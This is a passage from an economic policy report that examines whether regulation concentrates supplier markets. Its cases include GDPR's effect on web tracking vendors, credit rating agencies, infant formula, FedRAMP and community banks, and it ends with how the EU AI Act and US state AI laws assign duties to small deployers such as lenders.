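Google and Facebook account for all of the overall increase in concentration. The combined share of Google's products rose from 28.8% to 31.9% of all links between websites and vendors, and Facebook's share rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. When Johnson and colleagues exclude both companies, concentration among the remaining vendors falls slightly, from 46 to 43.

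The index rose by 19.3% among vendors that probably handle personal data and by 5.6% among the others, so the effect was strongest where the law applied most directly. Visitors' consent had little to do with the increase, although many people expected it to matter because visitors might agree more readily to share data with a company they know. The index rose by 17.8% on sites that used a known consent tool and by 16.8% on sites that did not, so the increase came from the websites' own choices of vendor.

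It is less clear why websites preferred the large vendors. Johnson and colleagues speculate that these vendors offered a better product or better compliance, but their data cannot separate the two. Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's standard system for passing on consent, which made them harder to use lawfully, yet websites kept them. That seems to favour the better-product explanation, although Google also brought several advertising vendors under its own contracts and handled their compliance.

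### Fear of enforcement

The researchers' model makes a website's decision depend on how likely it thinks a fine is. The website buys some amount of each vendor's service, and each service adds to its revenue R, though by less and less as it buys more. Its expected profit is

(1 − φ − 0.04α)R − payments to vendors,

where φ is the share of revenue that goes on the goods it sells, and α is the probability, in the website's own estimate, that a regulator will catch it breaking the law and take 4% of its revenue. Vendors differ in what their services cost to supply. When α rises, every service becomes worth less to the website. Vendors with low costs can accept a lower price and lose few sales, while those with high costs lose many or have to leave.

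Suppose two vendors sell unrelated services, each worth up to 1 per unit to a website, and the services cost 0.1 and 0.9 per unit to supply. In the model, the low-cost vendor sells 0.45 units and the high-cost vendor sells 0.05. If the law treats both vendors alike and fear of a fine lowers the value of both services by a tenth, the low-cost vendor still sells 0.44 units and the high-cost vendor sells nothing.

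The data fit several of the model's predictions. Sites with more traffic, more advertisements and richer visitors had more revenue at stake, and they cut more vendors in the first week. So did sites with only a small share of EU visitors, which risked a fine based on their worldwide revenue to keep a small amount of European business.

The size of the reaction fits the model less well. A site that only publishes content has no goods to pay for, so φ is zero, and even if it were certain of a 4% fine, its vendors' services would lose only 4% of their worth. Under the model's formula, such a site would drop at most about 4% of its vendors, but real websites dropped 15%. An online shop that spends 80% of its revenue on stock would react more strongly, because 4% of revenue is a fifth of what it has left. A more likely reason for the gap is that the model leaves out the law's €20 million maximum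 fine, which applies when it exceeds 4% of revenue. For a site with €1 million in revenue, the largest possible fine was 20 times its revenue, so a cautious owner might have removed a few trackers even if that fine seemed unlikely.

Regulators fined nobody over website vendors in 2018. In a later survey, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities reported that they lacked the staff, money and technology to do their job. Websites therefore cut vendors because they feared enforcement, and that fear could change.

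### Why the market still looks unconcentrated

An HHI of 171 is extremely low. The 2010 US merger guidelines, which Johnson and colleagues use as their benchmark, class a market as unconcentrated below 1,500 and highly concentrated above 2,500. On this scale, the market went from very unconcentrated to very slightly less so, although R Street's article on regulation and monopoly presents the rise to 171 as a sudden consolidation.

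Part of the reason is how the researchers define market share. A website can use many vendors at once, so they count each link between a site and a vendor as one unit of sales. The average site had 14.5 vendors, so a vendor present on every site in the sample would have a share of only about 7%. In advertising, where the average site used 4.35 vendors, Google's platform was on 62.8% of sites but had a share of 14.5%. An index built from these shares stays low even if every site depends on the same company.

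The overall figure also treats Google's products as separate vendors. If Google counts as one company, its 28.8% share alone contributes 829 points to the index. With Facebook and the rest added, the index would have risen from roughly 860 to roughly 1,050, or by more than a fifth. The market would still count as unconcentrated, but it would be much closer to the threshold. Three of the five categories in the table were already well above 2,500 just before the deadline.

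The number of sites that depend on a vendor is a better measure of whether customers would fail together than the vendor's market share, and that number fell. The share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3% to 72.0% in a week. Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2%, and Facebook from 49.8% to 45.0%. An outage or a security breach at any of these would have affected fewer websites after the law than before. Google still gained market share because its rivals lost proportionally more sites.

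The GDPR is the best-measured case of a rule that concentrated a vendor market. It supports the critics' claim that regulation concentrates supply, at least briefly, but goes against their claim that concentration makes customers fail together. The websites mostly dropped small vendors without replacing them, whereas the usual inference from a rising HHI to a rising risk of joint failure assumes that customers who leave a small vendor move to a large one.

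### How long it lasted

By December 2018, the average site used as many vendors as it had before the GDPR deadline, and the overall concentration index was back to its old level. The index for advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely, was still 6.3% higher. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version of the study published in *Management Science* in 2023, reports the same pattern.

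Only a third of the links that broke in the first week had returned by the end of the year, and most of the recovery came from websites adding vendors that were new to them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the recovery may have happened because websites stopped expecting fines, or because the industry kept growing as it had for two decades.

They have some evidence for the first. In a 2008 survey, people responsible for data at 4,835 organisations rated how strict their national regulator was compared with others in the EU. Websites whose visitors came mainly from countries with lax regulators, such as Bulgaria and Greece, were back to their old number of vendors by July. Those under strict regulators, such as Germany's and Sweden's, took until the end of the year. Sites under strict regulators made slightly smaller cuts in the first week, which doesn't fit this pattern neatly, but the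 researchers suspect that some had removed vendors before the scans began.

The second explanation is harder to test here because this study has no control group. Sites outside the EU also changed how they treated European visitors, so they could not serve as one. Lukic, Miller and Skiera (2021), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, used the browsing records of five million people in the EU and the US who visited 718 websites between April 2018 and December 2019. Their control group was American visitors to sites aimed at people outside the EU. They estimate that, over the whole period after the deadline, sites covered by the law used 12 tracking companies on average and would have used 13 without it, a reduction of about 8%. Compared with the control group, these sites cut their tracking at first and increased it later.

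The average therefore doesn't show whether any of the reduction remained at the end of 2019. Lukic and colleagues did not measure concentration, and whether the law had a lasting effect on it is just as uncertain, because nobody knows how the index would have changed in 2018 without the GDPR. Results in this field also depend on the method. Of the six earlier tracking studies that Lukic and colleagues list, three found a fall followed by a rise, and the other three found either no significant change or a fall that the researchers did not attribute to the law.

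Peukert and co-authors (2022) provide the main independent check on the rise in concentration. They tracked more than 110,000 websites using public data that record what an American visitor would encounter. These websites also used fewer vendors after the GDPR, including websites that the law did not cover. Google lost less than its competitors and gained market share, as in the smaller study. The agreement is reassuring because the two teams collected their data separately and from opposite sides of the Atlantic.

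The studies differ on how far the law's influence reached. Johnson and colleagues compared American and French visitors three months after the deadline. On mainly European sites, Americans encountered about as many vendors as Europeans had before the GDPR, so any spillover to American visitors on those sites seems to have ended by then. On sites with few EU visitors, Americans encountered about six more vendors than Europeans did. Many websites had evidently learned to run one version for people the law protects and another for everyone else.

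Johnson and colleagues prefer their one-week estimate because other trends had little time to interfere and because it may show what a consistently enforced GDPR would do. The second reason is weaker, because under consistent enforcement small vendors would also have had a reason and the time to make their products compliant, and they had neither in that one week in May 2018.

### What the law cost small and large firms

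The argument about AI also depends on whether the GDPR cost small firms more. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, using billing records from one of the world's largest cloud providers. Their February 2026 revision covers about 37,000 firms. They compared firms that used only European data centres with firms that used only American ones, matching them by industry and by cloud use before the law. The two groups followed parallel trends until 2018. Two years after the GDPR deadline, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the American group.

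The fall in computing suggests that firms did more than delete files they never used. It also helps the researchers estimate how much more expensive data became. Firms use data and computing together and cannot easily replace one with the other. The researchers estimate that a 10% rise in the price of data relative to computing increases the ratio of computing to data by only 3% to 4%, so even a small shift away from data implies a large rise in the cost of data. For example, if a firm's ratio of computing to data rises by about 8% compared with similar American firms, data must have become about 22% more expensive for it.

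The 22% is an average, up from 20% in an earlier version of the paper. It is an implied cost increase, inferred from how firms behaved, and includes both the work of handling people's requests and the fear of fines. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the GDPR, computing technology in each European industry would have followed the American trend. The increase fell steadily with firm size, from 29% for the smallest fifth of firms to 14% for the largest fifth.

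Demirer and colleagues estimate only costs that grow with the amount of data. They leave out fixed costs, such as the salary of a data protection officer, because these don't affect how much data a firm chooses to store. Small firms were therefore at a disadvantage even on the costs that economists expect to be proportional to data, and the fixed costs discussed in the previous section add to that disadvantage.

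The disadvantage was still small because data is a minor part of what most firms spend. It accounts for 23% of their combined spending on data and computing, which is about 12% of revenue in software, 5% in services and 3% in manufacturing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that total production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. If the spending shares are the same for firms of every size, costs rose by roughly 0.8% for the smallest software firms and 0.4% for the largest. A gap of 0.4% of costs would hurt firms with thin margins, but it seems unlikely to drive most small firms out of a market.

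Evidence on profits supports the same conclusion but is less reliable. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared firms in 61 countries by how much their industry sold to the EU. It estimated that exposure to the GDPR lowered profits by 8% and sales by 2% on average. The estimated fall in profits was almost double the average for small technology companies, while the effect on large ones such as Google and Facebook was not statistically significant.

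The estimate shrank before publication. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) dropped EU firms from the sample, because other shocks to the European economy could have affected those firms' profits, and measured exposure only by sales to European consumers. They found that profits at technology firms fell by 2.1%, sales didn't change, and the effect faded after about a year. They still conclude that smaller companies bore most of the burden, but they do not insist that the GDPR caused the fall in profits.

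Both studies use a database that overrepresents large, old and productive firms, and a firm may disappear from it only because the database stopped covering it. They therefore provide little evidence about firms that closed or never started. Janssen and co-authors fill part of that gap with a study of the Google Play store, which found that the GDPR drove apps out and discouraged the development of new ones. Reviewing the economic research five years after the deadline, Johnson (2024) concludes that the law sped up market exit and slowed entry. Venture capital for technology firms also fell, most of all for those that depended on data.

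These losses could affect concentration for longer than anything in the website scans. A site can take on a new vendor in December to replace the one it dropped in May, but only if the new vendor exists. On the other hand, many apps have very few users, and losing one of those doesn't change who holds the market.

### Tracing R Street's figures

An R Street Institute article bases much of its case that regulation creates monopolies on three numbers from this research. All three come from real studies, but none supports as strong a conclusion as the article draws from it.

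The first is the 17% rise in concentration among web technology vendors within a week. The article gets the number and the market right, but it leaves out that the overall index rose only from 146 to 171 and had returned to its starting point by the end of the year, and that the large platforms also lost websites. The article also argues that the law's consent rules favour companies like Google and Meta. That may be true of companies that ask consumers directly, but consent didn't explain the concentration among vendors.

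The second is a 12% fall in profits at small IT firms, compared with 4.6% at large ones. R Street names no study. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, attributes the figures to a paper by Frey and Presidente that went through several versions. The 2022 draft found no statistically significant effect on the largest technology companies, so the exact 4.6% figure for large firms deserves little weight. The published version puts the fall for technology firms as a whole at 2.1% and describes it as probably temporary. Small firms did worse in every version, so the direction of the claim holds, but the sizes are out of date.

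The third is the statement that the GDPR "effectively functioned like a 25 percent tax on smaller companies". It goes back to Demirer and colleagues through an article by MIT's business school, Walsh's *GDPR reduced firms’ data and computation use*, which likened the law to a 25% tax on the smallest firms in the sample. The article meant a tax on the cost of data, but a reader who sees only the quoted statement will take it for a tax on the company. The revised estimate is higher, at 29%, but it applies to an input that makes up at most a few per cent of most firms' costs. On the rough calculation above, it adds less than 1% to the total costs of even a small software firm.

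### What carries over to AI

A company choosing an AI provider under a new safety law is in a similar position to websites in May 2018. It doesn't know exactly what the law requires or how regulators will behave, and it may be liable for what a supplier does. Most websites waited until the last few days and then kept the most widely used vendors, before any regulator had fined a website over its vendors. If AI deployers behave similarly, the first effects on concentration should appear around legal deadlines, in the uses that the law treats as risky. A rule on loan decisions would then affect the choice of loan-screening software much more than the choice of a writing assistant.

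The effect should also depend on whether deployers continue to expect enforcement. Concentration fell back in 2018 at least partly because websites decided they could ignore some of the risk of enforcement, and a safety regulator wouldn't want to reduce concentration that way.

Other parts of the GDPR case apply poorly to AI. A website can delete a tracker and still work, and the average site had more than a dozen. A lender that uses AI to read loan applications needs a model, so if it drops a small provider, it has to switch to another, build its own or stop using AI for the task. The GDPR reduced the number of websites that depended on Google because websites could manage with fewer vendors. An AI rule with the same effect on which vendors customers prefer could increase the number of lenders that depend on the largest provider.

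The GDPR also made it riskier to give data to outside vendors, which discouraged firms from using them. An AI rule may instead put its heaviest duties on whoever develops or substantially changes a model, which would encourage firms to buy models rather than build or modify their own. The 17% figure does not measure how strong that incentive would be.

The rebound may not carry over to AI either. Adding a tracker to a web page takes a few lines of code, so websites could easily reverse a mistaken or overcautious choice. A bank that changes the model behind its credit decisions has to test the new one, document it and retrain its staff, so its first reaction to a rule could last for years, long after the doubt that caused it had gone.

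Cloud computing is a closer parallel to AI than web trackers are, because firms build their operations around it and find it costly to move. Demirer and colleagues found that EU firms used less cloud storage and computing after the GDPR but were less likely than American firms to leave the cloud. They made this comparison to check whether firms were moving data back to their own machines, and it does not measure which cloud providers gained customers. But the result is consistent with firms keeping a large outside supplier under a new rule, even while buying less from it.

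## Other industries with a few certified suppliers

The GDPR studies measured which vendors websites kept but did not examine what happened when one of those vendors failed. To test whether a rule can reduce the number of suppliers and lead to a joint failure, researchers need an industry that regulators have shaped for decades. Credit ratings and infant formula in the United States are two such industries, and each had a failure that hurt people across the country at once.

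These two industries are well documented because something went badly wrong in them. An industry with a few approved suppliers and an uneventful record rarely gets a congressional inquiry, so the two cases can show that rules can lead to concentration and then joint failure, but not how often this happens. Each failure also had several causes, and we can't observe what would have happened in the United States without the rules. Government cloud services and community banks did not have a joint failure of this sort, but both have figures from before and after a rule change, which makes it easier to test whether rules increase concentration.

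### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. John Moody published the first ones in 1909, and three more firms were publishing ratings by 1924, according to White's *A New Law for the Bond Rating Industry*. Investors bought the ratings in manuals and could ignore them.

By 1936, US bank regulators had barred banks from buying bonds rated below "investment grade", which starts at BBB on the Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale. State regulators then tied insurers' capital requirements to ratings. A company that wanted to sell bonds to banks and insurers now had to get a rating. The rules mentioned only "recognized rating manuals", which everyone took to mean those of Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

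In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided to base brokers' capital requirements on ratings too. It worried that a bogus agency could sell top grades to anyone who paid, so it created a category of recognised agencies and immediately put the three existing firms in it. It never published the criteria for joining, and an applicant could wait years for a letter from SEC staff. The SEC let in four more firms between 1975 and 2000, but they merged with one another or with Fitch, and by 2000 there were three again.

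White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that regulation put the three credit rating agencies at the centre of the bond market, and so virtually guaranteed that their mistakes would do serious damage. There were three agencies before the SEC's 1975 rule and three 25 years after it, so the rule did not create the concentration, though it probably helped to preserve it. White thinks economies of scale and the importance of reputation would have kept the number small anyway. The rules had a larger effect on how much depended on the agencies. A bank that distrusted a rating still had to obey it, so the agencies never faced a real market test.

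In 2001, Moody's and S&P both kept the energy company Enron at investment grade until five days before it filed for bankruptcy. The agencies later made a much bigger mistake in structured finance, in which banks pool mortgages or other loans and sell slices of the pool, called tranches, with different levels of risk. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that more than half of the structured securities that Moody's rated carried AAA, the highest grade. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

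The rating agencies corrected their ratings together. On 10 July 2007, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and S&P put $7.35 billion on watch for a possible downgrade, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. In the first two weeks of that month, the agencies also gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and related securities. Banks owned trillions of dollars' worth of such bonds and could not sell them. Each bank had looked safe to its own supervisor because its bonds had good ratings, an example of the regulator's dilemma that a rule had helped to produce.

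It is impossible to isolate the credit rating agencies' share of the losses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, concluded that the crisis was set off by the collapse of a housing bubble fueled by low interest rates, easy credit, scant regulation and toxic mortgages. It also called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" (quoted on the finance blog Calculated Risk, 2011).

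Concentration does not fully explain why the rating agencies failed together. They were separate companies with their own analysts, and if their mistakes had been independent, a second rating would have given investors some protection. But the companies that issue bonds had paid for the ratings since the early 1970s, so every agency had the same reason to give generous ratings.

More rating agencies might not have helped. Becker's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* covers the period when Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. The two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Flynn and Ghent's *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (2018) covers new agencies that began rating structured finance when the older ones had a terrible reputation. The newcomers gave higher ratings, and the older agencies seem to have become more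 generous where the newcomers gained ground. In both cases, the company being rated chose and paid the agency. The results may not apply to a lender that buys an AI model for its accuracy, but they would apply quite well to an AI safety auditor hired by the model's provider.

Congress opened the credit rating market in 2006. An agency that has issued ratings for three years can now apply for recognition, and the SEC has 90 days to approve it or start proceedings to refuse. The number of recognised agencies rose from five to ten, but the three large agencies' share of all outstanding ratings fell only from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.15% at the end of 2023, according to SEC staff (SEC, 2025). The 2023 share varies widely by type of bond.

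| Issuer or type of bond | Portion of all ratings | Share of the three large agencies | Largest other agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 76.8% | 98.9% | KBRA, 0.6% |
| Asset-backed securities | 8.8% | 67.2% | DBRS, 22.9% |
| Financial institutions | 7.4% | 88.6% | DBRS, 5.9% |
| Other companies | 5.9% | 86.4% | EJR, 6.7% |
| Insurers | 1.0% | 58.6% | A.M. Best, 33.4% |

These shares give an HHI of about 3,670 for the whole market and about 2,300 without government bonds. Smaller agencies have done best where they specialise. A.M. Best has rated insurers for decades and has more outstanding insurer ratings than any other agency. In 2023, KBRA rated 63% by value of new commercial mortgage securities that had no government-backed agency behind them, more than Moody's or S&P. The DBRS figure for asset-backed securities is partly the result of the agency moving many of its ratings there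 from the government category that year.

The ratings data fit two explanations for why the three agencies lost less than five percentage points in 16 years. The old entry barrier may never have mattered much, or decades of protection may have given the agencies a lead that open entry could not undo. The second explanation would be worrying for AI, because lawmakers could not then count on repealing a rule to reverse its effect on concentration.

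Other regulators also continued to rely on ratings after the 2006 law. The association of US state insurance regulators accepts ratings from any agency registered with the SEC when it sets insurers' capital requirements, but the SEC is legally barred from regulating the substance of ratings. In 2024, the association worried that accepting these ratings could amount to "blind reliance" and began planning its own checks.

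### Infant formula

When a factory closure disrupted the supply of infant formula, parents noticed within weeks, whereas the shared fault in credit ratings stayed hidden for years. In late 2021 and early 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates formula, received information about four infants who had fallen ill or died (Lowry, 2024, *FDA, USDA, and Congress Should Address Vulnerabilities in the Infant Formula Market*). Abbott, one of the largest makers, recalled products and stopped production at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and a national shortage followed. Much of the loss is hard to express in dollars, since formula is the only food that many babies can have in their first months.

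Critics blame the small number of infant formula makers on the FDA's safety rules, state purchasing contracts, and import tariffs. The contracts are for WIC, a federal programme that provides food to low-income mothers and young children. Each state, alone or in a group, gives its WIC business to the maker with the lowest price after a rebate. Cicero Institute's *Restoring Competition to the Infant Formula Market* (2026), an advocacy paper, calls the result a legal monopoly.

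The National Academies' *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (2024), a study ordered by Congress, cites an estimate that infants in WIC consume more than half of all US formula. If WIC makes up half of a state's market and the contract holder supplies all of the state's WIC formula, the contract alone adds 2,500 points to the state's HHI. That is the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2010 merger guidelines, so the contract can explain concentration within a state without any safety rule.

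The contracts explain less about the national market. If each of the fifty states had a contract with a different maker, every state would still be highly concentrated, but one closed plant would leave only one state short. The country has four large makers, and only three have bid for contracts in recent years, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report that FERN's *FTC* summarises. Scale, tariffs and safety rules could all have kept that number low. On safety rules, the FTC relies on some makers' claims that the FDA's testing and review make it too expensive to enter the market. Firms that want lighter rules have a reason to stress the cost, and the FTC did not estimate how many more makers there would be under such rules. The FTC also warned that reliance on one maker makes it hard to move products to a state that runs short, according to Kelloway, who quotes its findings in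 a newsletter on corporate power.

Imports could have filled the gap, but the United States ranked 147th of 171 countries in the amount of formula it imported between 2017 and 2019. Tariffs and the FDA's requirements both apply to foreign makers, so this ranking doesn't show how much each affected imports either.

The policies also make each other worse. A new maker has to pay the fixed cost of FDA review, and WIC contracts close half the market to it, which can double its fixed cost per tin. The same safety rule would therefore keep out fewer firms without the contracts. An AI rule could interact similarly with government purchasing if agencies chose a single model provider for most of their work.

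The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the contracts cut WIC's costs and raise shop prices only modestly, but leave states vulnerable to disruption (reported in Nestle, 2025, *Most enlightening report of the week*). States change suppliers in different years, so economists can compare a state that has just switched with one that hasn't, which the history of credit ratings does not allow.

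The National Academies' committee found that the whole formula sector needs to plan for disruptions, according to *What went wrong in 2022 baby formula crisis?* (Reiley, 2024). It addressed its recommendations to Congress, the FDA and the agriculture department, which runs WIC. Planning matters because, when there are few suppliers, a regulator that closes an unsafe plant protects the babies who would have used its formula but leaves other babies without any. A regulator that found a dangerous fault in a model behind most lenders' software would face the same dilemma.

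### Government cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services that US government agencies use. A service that FedRAMP has authorised can sell to many agencies after one review, so the scheme works like the certificates that could help an unknown vendor. For most of FedRAMP's history, however, services had to queue for authorisation. By mid-2024, it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. It completed 49 authorisations in fiscal 2024, which took more than a year on average, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

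Official figures on what applicants pay are much harder to find than figures on how long reviews take, but waiting is also a fixed cost. Suppose a start-up spends $100,000 a month on the staff who will run its government product. A 13-month review would cost it $1.3 million before its first federal sale, however large or small that sale is. A large provider can pay those salaries out of its other business.

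The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called 20x in March 2025. The redesign replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks that computers can read. By August 2025, GSA estimated that an authorisation took about five weeks, and GSA (2025) counted 124 new authorisations so far that fiscal year, about two and a half times the previous year's total.

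Little of that increase came from the new method. By the end of July, FedRAMP (2025) had authorised 118 services, only four of them through the 20x pilot. The rest went through the traditional process, which received only 69 new applications in the same period, so at least 45 of the services had been waiting since earlier years. At the end of September, FedRAMP reported that it had eliminated the backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. Its slow reviews had apparently been limiting the number of suppliers, and it could speed them up without lowering its security standard.

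Clearing a backlog gives only a one-time increase in authorisations. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reports that the scheme reached 500 services in 2026. Adding the 2025 authorisations to the mid-2024 total gives roughly 450 to 475, so growth has probably slowed since. The total can't confirm this, because services can also leave the list.

FedRAMP has given AI services priority since August 2025. The second phase of its 20x pilot accepted applications only from services that had passed the first phase, AI services with priority status, and tools that meet a critical need, such as software for managing compliance. It received 14 qualifying applications (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP granted the first pilot authorisations on 6 March 2026 and had approved six more providers by 27 April. These totals include the other groups, so they do not show how many AI providers were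 approved. A small AI firm that cannot get priority status might fall further behind, because its larger rivals go first.

The number of authorised services can also overstate the number of independent suppliers, because one company can have several services on the list, and 500 applications could all run in the data centres of three cloud companies. FedRAMP's record is therefore good evidence that the design of an approval process affects how many products a buyer can choose from, but weak evidence about market shares. It includes no joint failure, so it can't test whether concentrated supply makes customers fail together.

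### Community banks and the Dodd-Frank Act

Critics of regulation often cite the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened US banking rules after the financial crisis. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*, an article in the US news and opinion site The Dispatch, reports that the number of community banks, mostly small local lenders, fell 30% between 2012 and 2019, from 6,802 to 4,750. It concludes that a law meant to restrain the largest banks sped up the disappearance of their small competitors.

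The figures are correct and come from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. But the number of banks had been falling for a long time. According to the FDIC's *Structural Change Among Community and Noncommunity Banks* (2012), the number of insured banks and savings institutions fell from 17,901 in 1984 to 7,357 in 2011, an average of about 3.2% a year. From 2012 to 2019 the average fall was 4.3% a year, according to an FDIC update (2020).

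If the number of community banks had kept falling by 3.2% a year, about 5,230 of the 6,802 would have been left after eight years. The actual number was 4,750. On this rough calculation, the old trend would account for about three quarters of the 2,052 banks lost, and Dodd-Frank and everything else that changed would account for the remaining 480 or so.

The old trend may overstate how fast the number of banks would have fallen without the law, though, because it includes the waves of failures in earlier banking crises, while most of the failures from the 2008 crisis were over by 2012. Without the law, the decline might have slowed to well below 3.2%, and the law's effect would then be larger than 480 banks. Other figures also suggest a change around 2010. Community banks lost their share of commercial banking assets almost twice as fast after mid-2010 as in the four years before. The number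 of banks with assets between $100 million and $1 billion rose from about 3,800 in 1985 to 4,300 in 2010 and then fell to 3,900 by 2014, according to the American Banker opinion piece *Don't Blame Dodd-Frank for Dwindling Number of Community Banks*.

Its stronger evidence is that the number of banks with less than $100 million in assets fell from 13,000 in 1985 to 2,625 in 2010, before Dodd-Frank could have affected them. Brookings' *The community banks* (2016) also finds that the smallest banks account for most of the decline. Inflation explains some of this, because a bank can cross the $100 million line without growing in real terms.

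Since 1980, deregulation seems to have done more than regulation to reduce the number of banks. Bank Director's *Has Consolidation Killed the Community Bank?* (2014) reports that FDIC economists found the largest contributor to the decline was banking groups voluntarily closing charters after lawmakers relaxed the rules. A group that had needed a separate licensed bank for each area could now merge them into one, so many of the lost "banks" were never independent competitors.

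By contrast, the FDIC attributes the losses after 2012 mainly to voluntary mergers between unrelated banks, according to RegReport's *FDIC releases update of its 2012 study on community banks* (2020). Dodd-Frank may still have contributed, since a small bank's owners may sell because compliance has become too expensive. But The Dispatch's example of that expense is wrong. It describes a bank with $500 million in assets having to run the same kind of stress tests as a giant bank, when the law required those tests only of banks with more than $10 billion.

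Comparing banks just above that $10 billion threshold with those just below it would be a better test than counting banks, but it would miss the effects of rules that applied to every bank. The FDIC explains that the cost of those rules is hard to see even in the banks' accounts. If a bank's overhead stays flat after a new rule, compliance may have cost it nothing, or the bank may have moved staff to it from other work.

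## What AI rules cost and how small deployers respond

Most of the AI duties that would cost a small firm money do not apply yet, so firms' accounts cannot show what the rules cost. The evidence is researchers' advance estimates and firms' statements about their plans. Both depend on which duties apply to whom, and those rules changed in the EU as recently as July 2026.

### Who has to do what

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include judging whether a person is creditworthy. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Separately, developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, must document the model and have a policy on copyright. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), a paper on how such laws single out the largest models, explains that the Act presumes a model poses "systemic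 risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect and postponed them. According to the preamble of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities were late, which made the burden heavier than lawmakers had expected. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were glad of the extra time.

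California's SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four main obligations, some of which apply only to "large" developers. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, large developers are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and they must publish a plan for preventing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, through weapons, serious crimes or a model that escapes control. An outage or a misread payslip would not normally qualify, even if it affected many lenders.

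Amendments in March 2026 narrowed New York's RAISE Act by giving it the same revenue threshold as California's law. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes a similar law that Illinois passed in mid-2026, which also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year.

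| Rule | Who has the duties | Threshold | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency | Providers and deployers of chatbots and content generators | None by size | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as credit scoring | Providers, with lighter duties for deployers | The use, whatever the firm's size | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | Mainly providers, including product manufacturers | The type of product | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
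| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Ability to do a wide range of tasks | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developers | More than 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |

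The state laws apply to developers, so a small lender that uses a frontier model has no duties under them. These laws could affect the lender only by changing which models it can buy. In Europe the lender has its own duties, and how many it has depends on how it uses the software.

### When a deployer takes on a provider's duties

Under the AI Act, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it to use under its own name. Internal use counts, so a lender that builds a screening model for its own staff is a provider.

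Article 25 also gives a provider's duties to a company that started as a deployer, in three situations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows them in their current form:

1. The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its own compliance check, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.
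3. It takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose.

The third situation is the easiest to enter by accident because it covers general-purpose tools. A lender that subscribes to an office chatbot and uses it to score loan applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code.

The original provider must then help by handing over technical documents, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a large model company could put that prohibition in its terms of use. The lender would then have a provider's duties for a system it cannot inspect.

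The naming rule is less strict, since a contract can leave the duties with the original provider. A small lender that wants its own logo on a vendor's product without taking on those duties therefore needs a vendor that will agree to keep them.

### The small lender's three options

Suppose the 40-employee lender operates in the EU and screens personal loan applications. All three options below assume that the high-risk duties have started.

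If the deployer buys a vendor's product and uses it unchanged, it has nine duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, check that the data it feeds in is suitable, monitor the system and report problems, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also use the vendor's information in its data protection assessment, tell applicants about the AI, cooperate with regulators, and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

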